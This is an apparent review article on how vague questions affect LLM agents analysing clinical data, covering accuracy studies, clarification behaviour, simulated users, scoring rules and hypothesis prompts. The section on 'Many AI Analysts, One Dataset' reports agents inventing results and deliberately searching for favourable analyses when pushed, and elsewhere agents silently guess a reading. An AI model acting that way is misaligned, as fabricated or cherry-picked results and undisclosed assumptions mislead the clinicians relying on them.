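*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger fall, but on a different task. Hospitals report details of heart procedures to national registries, and trained staff called abstractors find those details in patients' records. In this study, Claude models did the abstractors' job for 25 patients by reading clinical notes, test reports and discharge summaries. They did not query a database or calculate anything across a group of patients.

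Before seeing the models' answers, abstractors sorted the registry's questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning they involved. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
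| Laboratory and physical measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

The fall from 96% to 62% depends heavily on one question, about arrival time. The 62% is the average of four questions, on which accuracy was 20% for arrival time, 60% for discharge time, 80% for the end of the procedure and 88% for the remaining one. Without arrival time, the average would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. Matheson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these two categories. The 26 questions in the two categories average 74%, so "from 96% to about 74%" is a safer summary.

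The two human abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before they discussed their differences. Matheson and colleagues argue that the hard questions therefore had right answers, which the models failed to work out from scattered and sometimes contradictory documents. But they did not record agreement for each category, so the abstractors could have disagreed often on hard questions and still reached 98% overall by agreeing on easy ones.

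The abstractors disagreed on 2% of 4,214 answers, or about 84. The 26 hardest questions produced at most 650 answers. Even if every disagreement had been among those answers, the abstractors would still have agreed on about 87% of them, compared with the models' accuracy of 74%. So at least about half of the models' errors on these questions must have been on answers where the abstractors agreed. The argument holds for the hard questions as a group, but not necessarily for each one. For example, arrival time accounts for only 25 answers, and the abstractors could have disagreed on many of them.

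Agreement among certified abstractors also doesn't show that the question is clear, because they may share conventions about which recorded time counts as the arrival, much as geneticists share a threshold for "significantly associated". The models received the registry's written definition but didn't have the abstractors' experience. They were told to decline when unsure, but they declined only 4.9% of the timing questions.

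The categories differ in other ways that affect accuracy. For arrival and discharge times, the models had to search the whole record, whereas for most questions they received selected documents. A yes-or-no question is also easier to guess than an exact time. Accuracy was only 48% on one apparently simple administrative question, which asked for a name. The study didn't test more precise versions of the hard questions, so it can't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from ambiguity.

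### Harmless rewording and lost information

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) compared two wordings of the same questions, using models that read records. They had 1,664 question-answer pairs from 183 patients, covering 21 kinds of question about breast cancer. They turned off randomness in the models' output, so any change in an answer could only come from the wording.

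The wording made little difference to the best models' average scores. Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% with the first wording and 94.2% with the second, and the other leading models' scores changed by less than a point. But a model's average can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much weaker model, scored 50.4% and 51.2%, yet it gave the same answer to both wordings only 43.4% of the time. Testers should report how many answers changed as well as the two averages.

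Even rare errors caused by wording can matter in medicine. For Llama-3.1-70B, automatic scoring found 38 pairs in which one wording produced a right answer and the other a wrong one. A cancer specialist reviewed them and found that in 16 pairs, or 0.96% of all pairs, the wrong answer was serious enough to influence a patient's care.

The researchers treat the two wordings as equivalent, and they usually are. For example, changing "has received" chemotherapy to "was a recipient of" chemotherapy doesn't change the meaning of the question. However, one question about "the maximum diameter of the largest breast tumor" becomes "How wide is the breast tumor?" Suppose a patient has two tumours, with maximum diameters of 12 and 20 mm. The answer to the first wording is 20 mm, but with the second it is unclear which tumour to measure. Both wordings give the same answer for a patient with a single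 round tumour, so the missing detail matters only in some records.

This study probably understates how much wording matters in ordinary use. The prompt listed the permitted answers, which can supply a detail missing from the question. For example, if "histological subtype" is shortened to "subtype", the options "ductal" and "lobular" make the meaning clear. The researchers also had the specialist answer the questions twice, two months apart, and discarded the 12.6% of cases in which the two answers differed. These presumably included many of the most ambiguous cases.

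### How to separate vagueness from difficulty

A better experiment uses paired questions that differ by a single detail, as described earlier. In October 2026, Wen, Dong and colleagues used such pairs in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* to test deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. These agents don't analyse databases, but the principle is the same.

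The researchers first examined how three junior researchers had revised their own requests to such an agent. Among 176 requests that gained information, 45% had originally lacked a limit such as a period or population, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove details of these kinds from complete questions, and two of the researchers checked the results. They scored every reply against what the complete question asked for. In symbols, if *S* is that score, the effect of removing a detail is the average of

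*S*(reply to the shortened question) − *S*(reply to the complete question)

Removing a limit or replacing a technical term with a generic word in the question significantly reduced how well the replies met the original request. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking only the citations would have missed the problem.

For data analysis, testers should add a third version that changes the words but keeps every detail. For the EGFR question, it might state the rule for patients without scans in different words. Suppose an agent answers 85% of the precise questions correctly, 83% of the reworded ones and 60% of the vague ones. Rewording then accounts for 2 points of the 25-point drop, and the missing details account for 23. To measure difficulty as well, testers can repeat all three versions on data with a weaker signal, as Łabędzki and colleagues did with their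 short prompt.

A simple model helps explain why studies of vagueness can reach very different figures. Suppose an agent picks the intended reading of a vague question with probability *r*, and then carries out the analysis correctly with probability *a*. If the other readings give different answers, its accuracy on vague questions is *ar*, compared with *a* on precise ones. When only a fraction *f* of the questions is vague, average accuracy falls by

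*f* × *a* × (1 − *r*)

With *a* = 85% and *r* = 60%, accuracy falls by 34 points if every question is vague but only about 7 points if one in five is. The model also implies a smaller fall for a weaker agent. If *a* is 40% and *r* is unchanged, the fall is at most 16 points, because the agent would have failed most of the precise versions too. A small average effect may therefore mean that few questions were vague, or that the agent often failed even the precise ones.

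Experiments that compare two wordings need a fair number of questions. If an agent gets one version right and the other wrong in a share *D* of *n* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is roughly 1.96√(*D*/*n*). With *D* = 20%, 100 pairs give a margin of about 9 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes about 300 pairs. Running each version several times helps separate the effect of wording from the agent's normal variation between runs.

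### How large the effect is

A reasonable estimate is that looser wording lowers accuracy by about 5 points on average across a mixed set of data-analysis questions, but the evidence is also compatible with no loss. This estimate rests mainly on the overall gap in SLEUTHBENCH and the two smaller experiments with the glucose agent. Judging from the Finnish records, rewording that keeps all the details seems to lower capable models' accuracy by about a point or less.

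Accuracy can fall considerably more when the wording hides which analysis the user wants. The best evidence for this is the 18-point gap on SLEUTHBENCH's feature questions, and the 13-point gain in the Indian study also supports it. A loss of 10 to 20 points is plausible for such questions but not well established. None of these experiments measured how accuracy changes when single details are removed from questions about a hospital database, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

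Most of the difficulty remains when questions are worded precisely. The six models in SLEUTHBENCH still got about half of the feature questions wrong when they were worded in technical language, and the average score fell by nearly half when the traces in the supply-chain data were weaker. A hospital that gets poor results from an agent may not be able to fix them by wording its questions more precisely.

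These averages are a poor guide to any single question, and how much accuracy a hospital loses will depend on how often its staff leave out details that change the answer. The hospital could estimate this loss by sampling its staff's real questions, having an expert write a precise version of each, and running both versions on its own data.

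## Why vague questions fail, and what happens when the agent can ask

A vague question has several readings, but the tester stores the answer to only one of them. An agent that silently picks another reading gets no credit, even if its analysis is correct. Some tests let the agent ask the user what they meant, but the tester must then decide how to simulate the user and how to score the agent's questions.

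### How guessing lowers the score

The model in the previous section assumed that an unintended reading never gives the right answer. Without that assumption, the agent's expected accuracy is

accuracy = *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent chooses the intended reading, *e* is the chance that it then carries out the analysis correctly, and *c* is the chance that its answer to some other reading happens to match the reference answer.

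Suppose *e* is 0.95 and *c* is 0. On a precise question, *p* is 1, so the agent scores 95%. If the question has two readings and the agent is equally likely to choose either, it scores 47.5%, although its skill hasn't changed. With three equally likely readings, it scores about 32%.

In practice *c* can be well above zero. If the other readings of a yes-or-no question give the same answer half the time, *c* is 0.5 and accuracy falls only to 72.5%. A wide tolerance also raises *c*, as does a small database in which many counts are 0 or 1. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that write database queries, defines a question as ambiguous if two or more queries correctly answer it and could give different results on some version of the database. The readings of such a question may therefore give the same answer on last year's records but different answers on this year's.

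Testers who have a precise and a vague version of each question can estimate *p* by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (accuracy on vague questions − *c*) / (*e* − *c*)

If an agent gets 95% of the precise questions and 60% of the vague ones right, and *c* is 10%, it chooses the intended reading about 59% of the time.

Repeated runs show whether an agent interprets a vague question the same way each time. Users have a better chance of noticing that something is wrong with the question if the interpretation varies than if it stays the same.

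An agent's score on vague questions depends partly on which meaning the tester had in mind. Suppose an agent takes "emergency patients" to mean patients who came through the emergency room 80% of the time, and patients with an urgent type of admission 20% of the time. The same replies score 76% if the tester meant the emergency room and 19% if the tester meant the type of admission. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) examined 15 sets of questions about tables and found that they mixed clear and ambiguous questions without any control. It concludes that such sets are unsuitable for measuring either accuracy or skill at interpretation.

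Human experts also interpret the same criteria differently. In *Reproducible variability*, by Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, nine teams of researchers tried to rebuild the patient group of a published study. All the teams had the same clinical codes and tools, so they could differ only in how they turned the criteria into logic. According to the summary in *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023), the teams fully matched the original on an average of four criteria out of ten, and their groups ranged from a third to ten times the size of the original.

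The usual reply to the objection is that a good analyst would ask which patients the user meant, or at least state an assumption. That standard is fair, but a test can apply it only if it gives credit for asking. Many question sets accept only one answer, so an agent that asks scores zero, while one that guesses scores *p* × *e* on average. A low score on vague questions in such a test mostly shows that the agent's habits differ from the tester's. Guessing without telling the user is still a fault in a hospital, but the test needs a different scoring rule to detect it.

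### One dataset and opposite conclusions

Agents can also disagree when they are told exactly what to estimate. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. The three hypotheses concerned whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology.

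The agents, which used four models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 4,946 runs. A model judge, which the researchers call an auditor, rejected a third of them for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Results from the remaining 3,303 runs still varied widely. On the television question, the estimated effect was negative in some runs and positive in others. The analyses differed in how many other variables they adjusted for, which kind of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors and how they combined election years.

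Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, from a sceptical prompt to one that told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two prompts, depending on the dataset. Most of this difference came from agents deliberately searching for a favourable analysis. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so a doctor who hints at the expected answer would probably shift the result much less than one who keeps asking for supporting evidence.

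The judgment of which analyses were defensible came from an auditor that was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme prompt but only 23% of those with the neutral one. If it accepted weak analyses, the results of competent ones vary less than they appear to. But an earlier study with human researchers suggests that the disagreement is real. Of the 29 teams that analysed the soccer data for that study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

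More detailed instructions seem to help. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. However, the test covered only one method on a famous dataset, and some agents in pilot runs had recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data.

This limits the earlier advice to define the target and leave the method to the agent. Defensible methods can disagree on real data, and when they do, *p* has to cover the choice of method as well as the target. The question should then specify the method, or the scoring should accept the answer each defensible method gives.

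### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Agents rarely ask for clarification on their own. In the October 2026 study of deep research agents, Wen and colleagues sorted replies to underspecified questions by whether the agent asked the user to clarify, stated an assumption and continued, or answered with no sign of having noticed the gap ("unaware"). A language model did the sorting and agreed closely with people on a sample of 192 replies (kappa 0.92).

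The table shows results for the vaguest versions of the questions, from which the researchers had removed every kind of detail they could. Each range covers three question sets. The last column shows how far the score for meeting the original request fell, relative to the score on the complete question.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware | Fall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% | 36–63% |
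| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% | 26–65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% | 40–60% |

The agents seem to have filled the gaps with what they had learned in training. When the questions had less detail, a smaller share of the words in the agents' searches came from the user's question, and a larger share appeared in neither the question nor anything the agent had retrieved. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote largely about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the agent kept its perfect score on a question about methotrexate for "moderate-to-severe" eczema when that phrase was removed, because it discussed severe disease anyway. In the formula, *p* was low for the first question and close to 1 for the second.

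In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Their score also doesn't count the benefit of letting the user see and correct what the agent assumed. A reply that only asks a question would score badly too, so some of GPT-5.4's loss may come from rightly asking for clarification.

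The shares may differ for agents that query databases. A database agent can see when two columns match the user's phrase, which should make some kinds of vagueness easier to notice.

### EHR-ChatQA, a test with a simulated user

Lee and colleagues presented EHR-ChatQA, the test on intensive-care records introduced earlier, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The agent has instructions to ask the user about ambiguous requests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash plays the user.

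The simulated user receives a written goal and rules. It must open with a short, broad request, reveal details gradually, and leave the choice of tables and columns to the agent. It cannot see the database or the reference answer, so it can't reveal either. In one task the goal is to count the patients admitted in the past 90 days with a family history of breast cancer, and in one run the user began by asking how many patients had "certain conditions".

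The agent has six tools. Two list the tables and show their columns, two search a column for matching values, one searches the web and one runs SQL. The value searches help with value mismatch, which Lee and colleagues build into the tasks by replacing database terms with everyday words. One of them matches text. The breast cancer entry, for example, reads "family history of malignant neoplasm of breast", so a text search for "breast" finds it but one for "breast cancer" does not. The other looks for terms with a similar meaning. A web search can supply connections that both miss, such as Coumadin being a brand of warfarin.

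Value mismatch needs a different remedy from vagueness. The agent should ask which period or group of patients the user has in mind, because only the user knows. But it should look up how the database spells a diagnosis, which the user doesn't know. In one run of the breast cancer task, the agent asked which conditions the user meant, searched the diagnosis descriptions and correctly found one patient. In another, it usefully asked what "recently" meant, but also asked where the database stored family history, which the user could not know. It then searched a list of clinical measurements instead of diagnoses and failed, but it told the user that it couldn't find the information.

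The tasks are of two types. In the 286 incremental tasks, the user adds conditions to a request one at a time. In the 80 adaptive tasks, the user's next request depends on what the agent finds. For example, a user asks when a patient was prescribed carbamazepine for epilepsy. The agent finds that the patient was never prescribed it, so the user asks about other classes of epilepsy drug, and the agent has to work out that levetiracetam counts.

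Lee and colleagues ran every task five times. The table shows four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Incremental: average | At least once | All five | Adaptive: average | At least once | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |
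| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5% | 68.9% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 41.2% | 1.2% |

For o4-mini, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is 39 points on incremental tasks and 59 points on adaptive ones. Lee and colleagues minimised randomness in the agents' output, so they attribute the variation to the simulated user, who phrased the same request differently each time. Hospital staff would vary at least as much. GPT-4o's lead in the last column, 11.2% to 7.5%, means little because it is nine tasks against six out of 80. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

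The researchers also read failed conversations from o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They separated tasks the agent failed all five times from tasks it sometimes got right.

| Cause of failure | Failed all five times | Sometimes succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find all the matching database terms | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Wrote a faulty SQL query | 25.9% | 75.0% |
| Lacked clinical knowledge | 14.8% | 5.0% |
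| Broke a rule of the task | 7.4% | 5.0% |

The percentages could come from samples as small as 27 and 20 failures, so they are rough, but the difference between the columns makes sense. If an agent doesn't connect "wbc" with "leukocytes", rewording the rest of the request won't help, and it fails every time. The intermittent failures often came from losing track of the conversation. An agent asked about patients with diabetes might respond to "And what about their age, specifically over 65?" by searching for all patients over 65.

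None of these categories is a failure to ask, so EHR-ChatQA measures database work during a conversation more than skill at clarification. The agents' instructions also settle some otherwise vague details, for instance by stating that "within N days" includes the boundaries. Longer conversations tended to end in failure, even among runs of the same task, but this doesn't show that asking is harmful, because a struggling agent may take more turns.

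### What asking can and cannot fix

Suppose an agent asks about the missing detail and applies the reply in a share *s* of conversations, and guesses in the rest. Its chance of using the intended reading rises from *p* to *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. With *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.6, this chance is 0.8, and accuracy rises from 47.5% to 76% if *e* stays at 0.95. Asking does not improve *e*, which can be the larger problem for weaker models.

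Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models in ABISS. The stronger ones usually stopped asking once they had a relevant reply, as they should, but their queries were often still wrong. Even when the researchers told the models which kind of ambiguity each question contained, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose only from 17.6% to 32.3% on one collection of databases and from 22.6% to 39.8% on another. Faulty reference queries explain some of the shortfall. Two experts who checked a small sample from the first collection judged only 75% of the reference queries correct. Errors at that rate would lower every model's score, but they can't account for most of the gap between 32% and a good result.

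### What a simulated user can distort

A simulated user can make a task impossible by leaving out part of the goal. In EHR-ChatQA, another model checks each finished conversation, and Lee and colleagues rerun those in which the simulated user broke its rules. Omitted conditions made up 41.8% of the user errors that caused reruns, and ending the conversation too early made up 19.5%. The researchers also inspected 100 conversations themselves and found that the checker had wrongly rejected 10% and wrongly accepted 9%, though none of the missed errors was critical.

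A simulated user who is too helpful causes the opposite problem. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. The simulated users' most common failure in that study had almost no visible effect on the agent's score, so a tester who looked only at scores would miss it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than people, volunteered more information at the start and showed less real uncertainty. Agents also succeeded more often with the simulated users. Using a more capable model to play the user did not reliably make the simulation more realistic.

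The bias can also work against the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from the same benchmark with participants in four countries. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, as large as many of the differences between agents that testers want to measure.

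Both studies concern customer service, where people usually know what they want. A doctor may not have thought about how to handle missing scans until someone asks, and may then be unsure. A simulated doctor with the full specification in its instructions always has an answer, so a test that uses one probably overstates how much an agent can resolve by asking a single question.

Simulated users are also poor judges of the result. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example of a simulated user that approved equally of finished image files and of only the prompts for making them. Testers should score the final answer by comparing it with the reference answer, not by whether the simulated user seems satisfied.

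A script removes much of the variation. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, each missing detail has a prepared reply, given only if the agent asks about it, so every agent gets the same information for the same question. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is a language model, but it answers only from the intended reading and dismisses questions that can't be answered from it. Scripts are less natural and may fail to recognise an unusual but sensible question, but consistency matters more for comparing agents. A hospital deciding whether to use an agent should also test it in conversations with some of its own staff.

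### Scoring questions, assumptions and multiple answers

If only the final result counts, an agent can get credit for a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, reviewed successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 38 of 44 successes by two of the models, Terra and Gemini, the agent had chosen an item while the request was still ambiguous. The intended item may often have been the one most agents would choose by default, which would explain so many correct guesses.

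Testers can prevent this by giving the agent the same vague request in two separate conversations. The user has a different reading in mind each time, and the two readings have different answers. The agent earns the point only if it is right both times. An agent that always assumes the same reading scores zero. When *e* is 0.95, an agent that picks a reading at random scores about 23%, and one that asks the user and uses the reply scores 0.95², or about 90%.

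This works only when a user is available to answer. If the agent can reply only once, the tester can list the defensible interpretations of the question and their answers in advance, as described earlier for the EGFR question, and score each kind of reply by its own rule.

| Reply | Full credit if | No credit if |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | It asks about a detail that separates the listed readings | It asks about something the question or the data already settle |
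| States an assumption | The assumption fixes a listed reading and the number is right for it | The number belongs to a different reading |
| Gives several answers | Each number has a label and is right, and the main readings are all there | It lists many numbers without explaining them |
| Gives a bare number | Never, but half credit if it matches a listed reading | It matches no defensible reading |

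Half credit for a bare number is a judgement call, and a hospital that worries about silent errors could reasonably give none. An agent that answers for several readings also has to get more numbers right. With *e* at 0.95 and independent errors, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. The tester should report how often each kind of reply occurred alongside the combined score, because two agents with the same total may behave very differently.

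Evaluators can also score the clarification separately from the analysis. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) has the agent write out the clarified question at the end of the conversation, so that a model judge can compare it with a hidden, fully specified version. If the clarified question is right but the number is wrong, the error is in the analysis. Sullutrone and colleagues label each of the agent's questions as relevant, technical (about a valid but secondary detail, such as the order of the results) or irrelevant. In a manual check, 87.8% of the labels were correct, which is accurate enough for broad comparisons between agents but not for judging a single conversation.

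A test that rewards agents for asking for clarification needs a matching penalty for asking too much, or an agent could score well by always asking. A reply raises the agent's chance of a correct answer by (1 − *p*)(*e* − *c*), where *p* is the probability that the agent's preferred reading is right, and *e* and *c* are its chances of answering correctly under the right and wrong readings. With *e* at 0.95 and *c* at 0, the gain is 47.5 percentage points when two readings are equally likely. When one reading is already 95% likely, the gain is less than 5 points, and stating the assumption is usually better than interrupting a busy doctor. Testers should therefore include precise questions in the same test set and report how often the agent asks for clarification it doesn't need.

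## Whether telling the agent to reason through hypotheses helps

When no user is available to answer a clarifying question, an agent can still consider several possibilities before answering. Testers can encourage this with a few sentences in the prompt. There are good reasons to expect this instruction to help with some questions, but the few direct tests have not shown that it makes agents more accurate.

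### The instruction and an example

A *hypothesis instruction* tells the agent to list possible readings of the question or possible explanations of a result, say what each one predicts in the data, test those predictions, and only then conclude. It might read:

> Before you answer, list the plausible ways to read the question and the plausible explanations for what it describes. For each, write down what the data should show if it is correct. Run checks whose results would differ between the possibilities. Then answer, name the possibilities you ruled out, and say which ones the data cannot separate.

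Suppose a laboratory manager asks, "Why did high potassium results become more common in March?" In these invented records, 200 of February's 4,000 tests were high (5%), compared with 360 of March's 4,000 (9%). Kidney disease raises potassium, but so does a slow journey to the laboratory, because blood cells leak potassium into the sample while it waits. The agent's trace might look like this:

| Explanation | Prediction | What the agent finds |
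|---|---|---|
| More patients had kidney disease | They account for a larger share of March's tests | 12% in both months |
| A new machine reads too high | Even samples that arrived promptly have more high results | 5% of prompt samples were high in both months |
| Samples waited too long | Only late samples have more high results | 210 of March's 1,000 late samples were high (21%), and February had no late samples |

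Before blaming the delays, the agent should check whether the late samples came mainly from kidney patients. If kidney patients account for 12% of the late samples too, delay is the best explanation. An agent that stopped at the first plausible idea could have blamed kidney disease, and the manager might well have believed it.

The question is also ambiguous, because "more common" could mean a larger share of tests or a larger share of patients. The agent can calculate both, and if they rose by a similar amount, the choice between them doesn't matter.

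### Step-by-step reasoning, planning and missing facts

Before 2025, the best-known instruction of this kind was to reason step by step, also called chain-of-thought prompting. It led language models to write out intermediate steps, which helped with arithmetic and logic. Many current models do this without being told. But an agent can reason step by step from only one interpretation of the question. If asked what share of EGFR patients responded, it might note that 36 patients had a scan and 24 responded, and correctly calculate 66.7%, without considering the 60% the doctor wanted.

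Planning the analysis first means choosing the tables, filters and statistics before writing any code. This can prevent careless errors, but it can also commit the agent to one interpretation of the question.

Supplying a missing fact differs from telling the agent to reason or plan. If the prompt states that the hospital counts patients without a scan as non-responders, the agent no longer has to choose how to count them. It could not have worked out the hospital's rule by reasoning or planning.

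### Direct tests

The most direct test is *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, November 2026), a benchmark on simulated chemistry. A catalyst turns a starting material into a product by one of 20 known mechanisms, and the agent has five experiments to help identify it. For each experiment it chooses three starting concentrations. Software then simulates the reaction and reports how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. The agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits best after the fifth experiment.

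The researchers compared their standard prompt with one that explicitly told the agent to state which mechanisms were still plausible, name the specific differences between them, design an experiment to test those differences, and predict what each mechanism would produce. Two model judges then scored 1,078 matched pairs of reasoning traces from nine models.

The written predictions improved for all nine models. Experiment design scores changed less, rising for some models and falling for others. Accuracy did not clearly improve for any model. The changes ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Seven of the nine models did slightly worse. The average change was about −2 points, plus or minus roughly 3 points if the models' results are independent. A large average benefit looks unlikely in this task, although a small one is possible.

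The improvement in the predictions is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the new prompt requested almost exactly what the judges' marking scheme rewarded. A specific prediction is also of little use if the experiment is poor. For example, in two traces produced with the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 had narrowed the same problem down to essentially the same mechanisms. Gemini proposed using very little starting material, because one mechanism needs a second molecule of it and would stall while the others continued. Mistral proposed adding some product, a test that had little to do with the main difference between its two leading candidate mechanisms.

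This result does not establish whether hypothesis instructions help in general, for two reasons. The standard prompt already told agents to hypothesise about plausible mechanisms, consider several at once and choose experiments that distinguish them, so the study compared general and detailed versions of the same advice. Also, the fitting software identified the mechanism, not the agent, so an instruction that helped agents interpret evidence but not choose experiments would have had no effect on this measure of accuracy.

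Gopal and Krishnan tested a similar procedure on stored data in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). Their agent, which used GPT-5.2, examined half an hour of measurements and logs from a failing computer system and had to identify which component failed, why and when. It was told to follow five steps: list every anomaly, group them by component and time, analyse each group, select a cause and reflect on the choice. They removed this procedure but kept the same evidence and tools. Separately, they added rules about which measurements indicate which fault. A language model had extracted these rules from solved cases on a sister system. The table shows how many of 78 cases the agent solved completely.

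| | Without fault rules | With fault rules |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step procedure | 11 | 28 |
| No procedure | 22 | 33 |

The agent did better without the procedure in both columns, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The fault rules gave a statistically significant benefit when the agent followed the procedure. Much of the procedure's apparent harm may have come from one criterion, which favoured the anomaly that started first. Removing only that criterion gave a net gain of 8 cases, compared with 11 for removing the whole procedure.

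This comparison also has no arm in which the agent worked without hypotheses. Even when it wasn't given the procedure, the agent had to list candidate causes with evidence and explain why it ruled some out, so the experiment mainly tested whether prescribing the order of work helps.

For databases, the nearest comparison tests how well a system finds the possible readings of a question. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a reading and another looks for a different one. The system turns each reading into a query, runs the queries, keeps readings whose results differ and asks the user to choose. The paper compares this system with a prompt that simply told the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce several readings. Both were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a system misses correct readings or adds wrong ones.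 On 440 questions, 131 of them ambiguous, the system scored 0.729 and the simple prompt 0.610. When the models could see only the layout of the database, the scores were 0.679 and 0.548.

Searching for an alternative reading and running it therefore seems to work better than simply asking for several readings. Some of the gain may come from extra model calls and from worked examples in the system's prompts. F1 also measures how well a system finds the possible readings, not how often it picks the intended one. For about a third of the questions, the system kept more results than the reference set contained, so it could ask users unnecessary questions. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) also improved coverage by writing out the readings before the queries, but found that producing all the valid readings remained hard.

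No study seems to have directly tested whether telling an agent to reason through hypotheses helps on clinical databases. Published studies typically evaluate a whole agent and don't compare it with and without such an instruction. *Evaluation of an agentic LLM chatbot for clinico-genomic analysis of AACR GENIE* (Thiriveedi and Kehl, 2026), for example, evaluates a whole agent on lung-cancer data. The case for using the instruction in a hospital therefore rests on general reasoning and on results from chemistry, computer failures and ambiguous database questions.

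### Plans, examples and rules

There is more evidence about other changes to an agent's prompt or design, and some have large effects. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Google system that answers questions about data from wearable devices and blood tests. Its data-science agent first uses a summary of the available data to write a plan in plain language. It then turns the plan into code and revises any code that fails to run.

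The agent's plans scored 75.6% on a marking scheme written by experts, compared with 53.7% for the Gemini 2 model without this design. The score for checking whether there were enough data improved most, from 5.3% to 66.5%. If the six parts of the marking scheme count equally, this part accounts for nearly half of the overall gain. Scores for the choice of statistical test did not differ significantly.

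In a separate coding test, the agent passed 75.5% of the checks on its first attempt and 79.0% with retries, compared with 58.4% for the model alone. Because the questions in this test already came with plans, the gain probably came from parts of the agent's design other than planning first.

Better plans don't necessarily mean the agent interpreted the question as intended. If a user asks "Am I getting more fit?", the agent might choose to compare average daily steps and resting heart rate over several months. Heydari and colleagues designed the agent to give at least one suitable answer, not every possible one, and the user can explore others in follow-up questions. That is reasonable for a fitness app but riskier for a hospital report, whose readers may never ask a follow-up question.

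The largest improvement came from examples and domain rules. In *SANE*, Gattung, Krüger and Reischl (2026) tested a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 on a database of experiments in which researchers treated cells with drugs. Given only the layout of the database, the model was correct in 29.9% of 572 cases. Adding examples, definitions of the field's terms, and rules such as which faulty images to exclude raised this to 97.2%.

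This gain of 67 points is weak evidence about reasoning, because the agent received information it had lacked. It may also overstate how much examples would help on other tests. A program generated the cases from 69 kinds of question, so a few good examples could cover much of the test. The 16 remaining errors are more relevant to vague questions. Ten were wrong judgements about whether the question contained enough information, and accuracy was 82% on the 22 deliberately underspecified questions, compared with 100% on simple ones.

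Extra information doesn't always help this much. When Ma and colleagues removed the database descriptions and the hints about data problems from their agents' prompts, average accuracy rose or fell by at most 5 points. In one case, a hint about corrupted identifiers that applied to other questions made an agent abandon a correct answer. These agents could explore the databases themselves, and they made more tool calls when the descriptions were missing. The SANE model had to write its query without exploring first, which may be why it depended so heavily on its prompt. Supplied evidence can also help agents that can explore. The precomputed statistics of Jia and colleagues helped such agents on questions about how columns affect an outcome.

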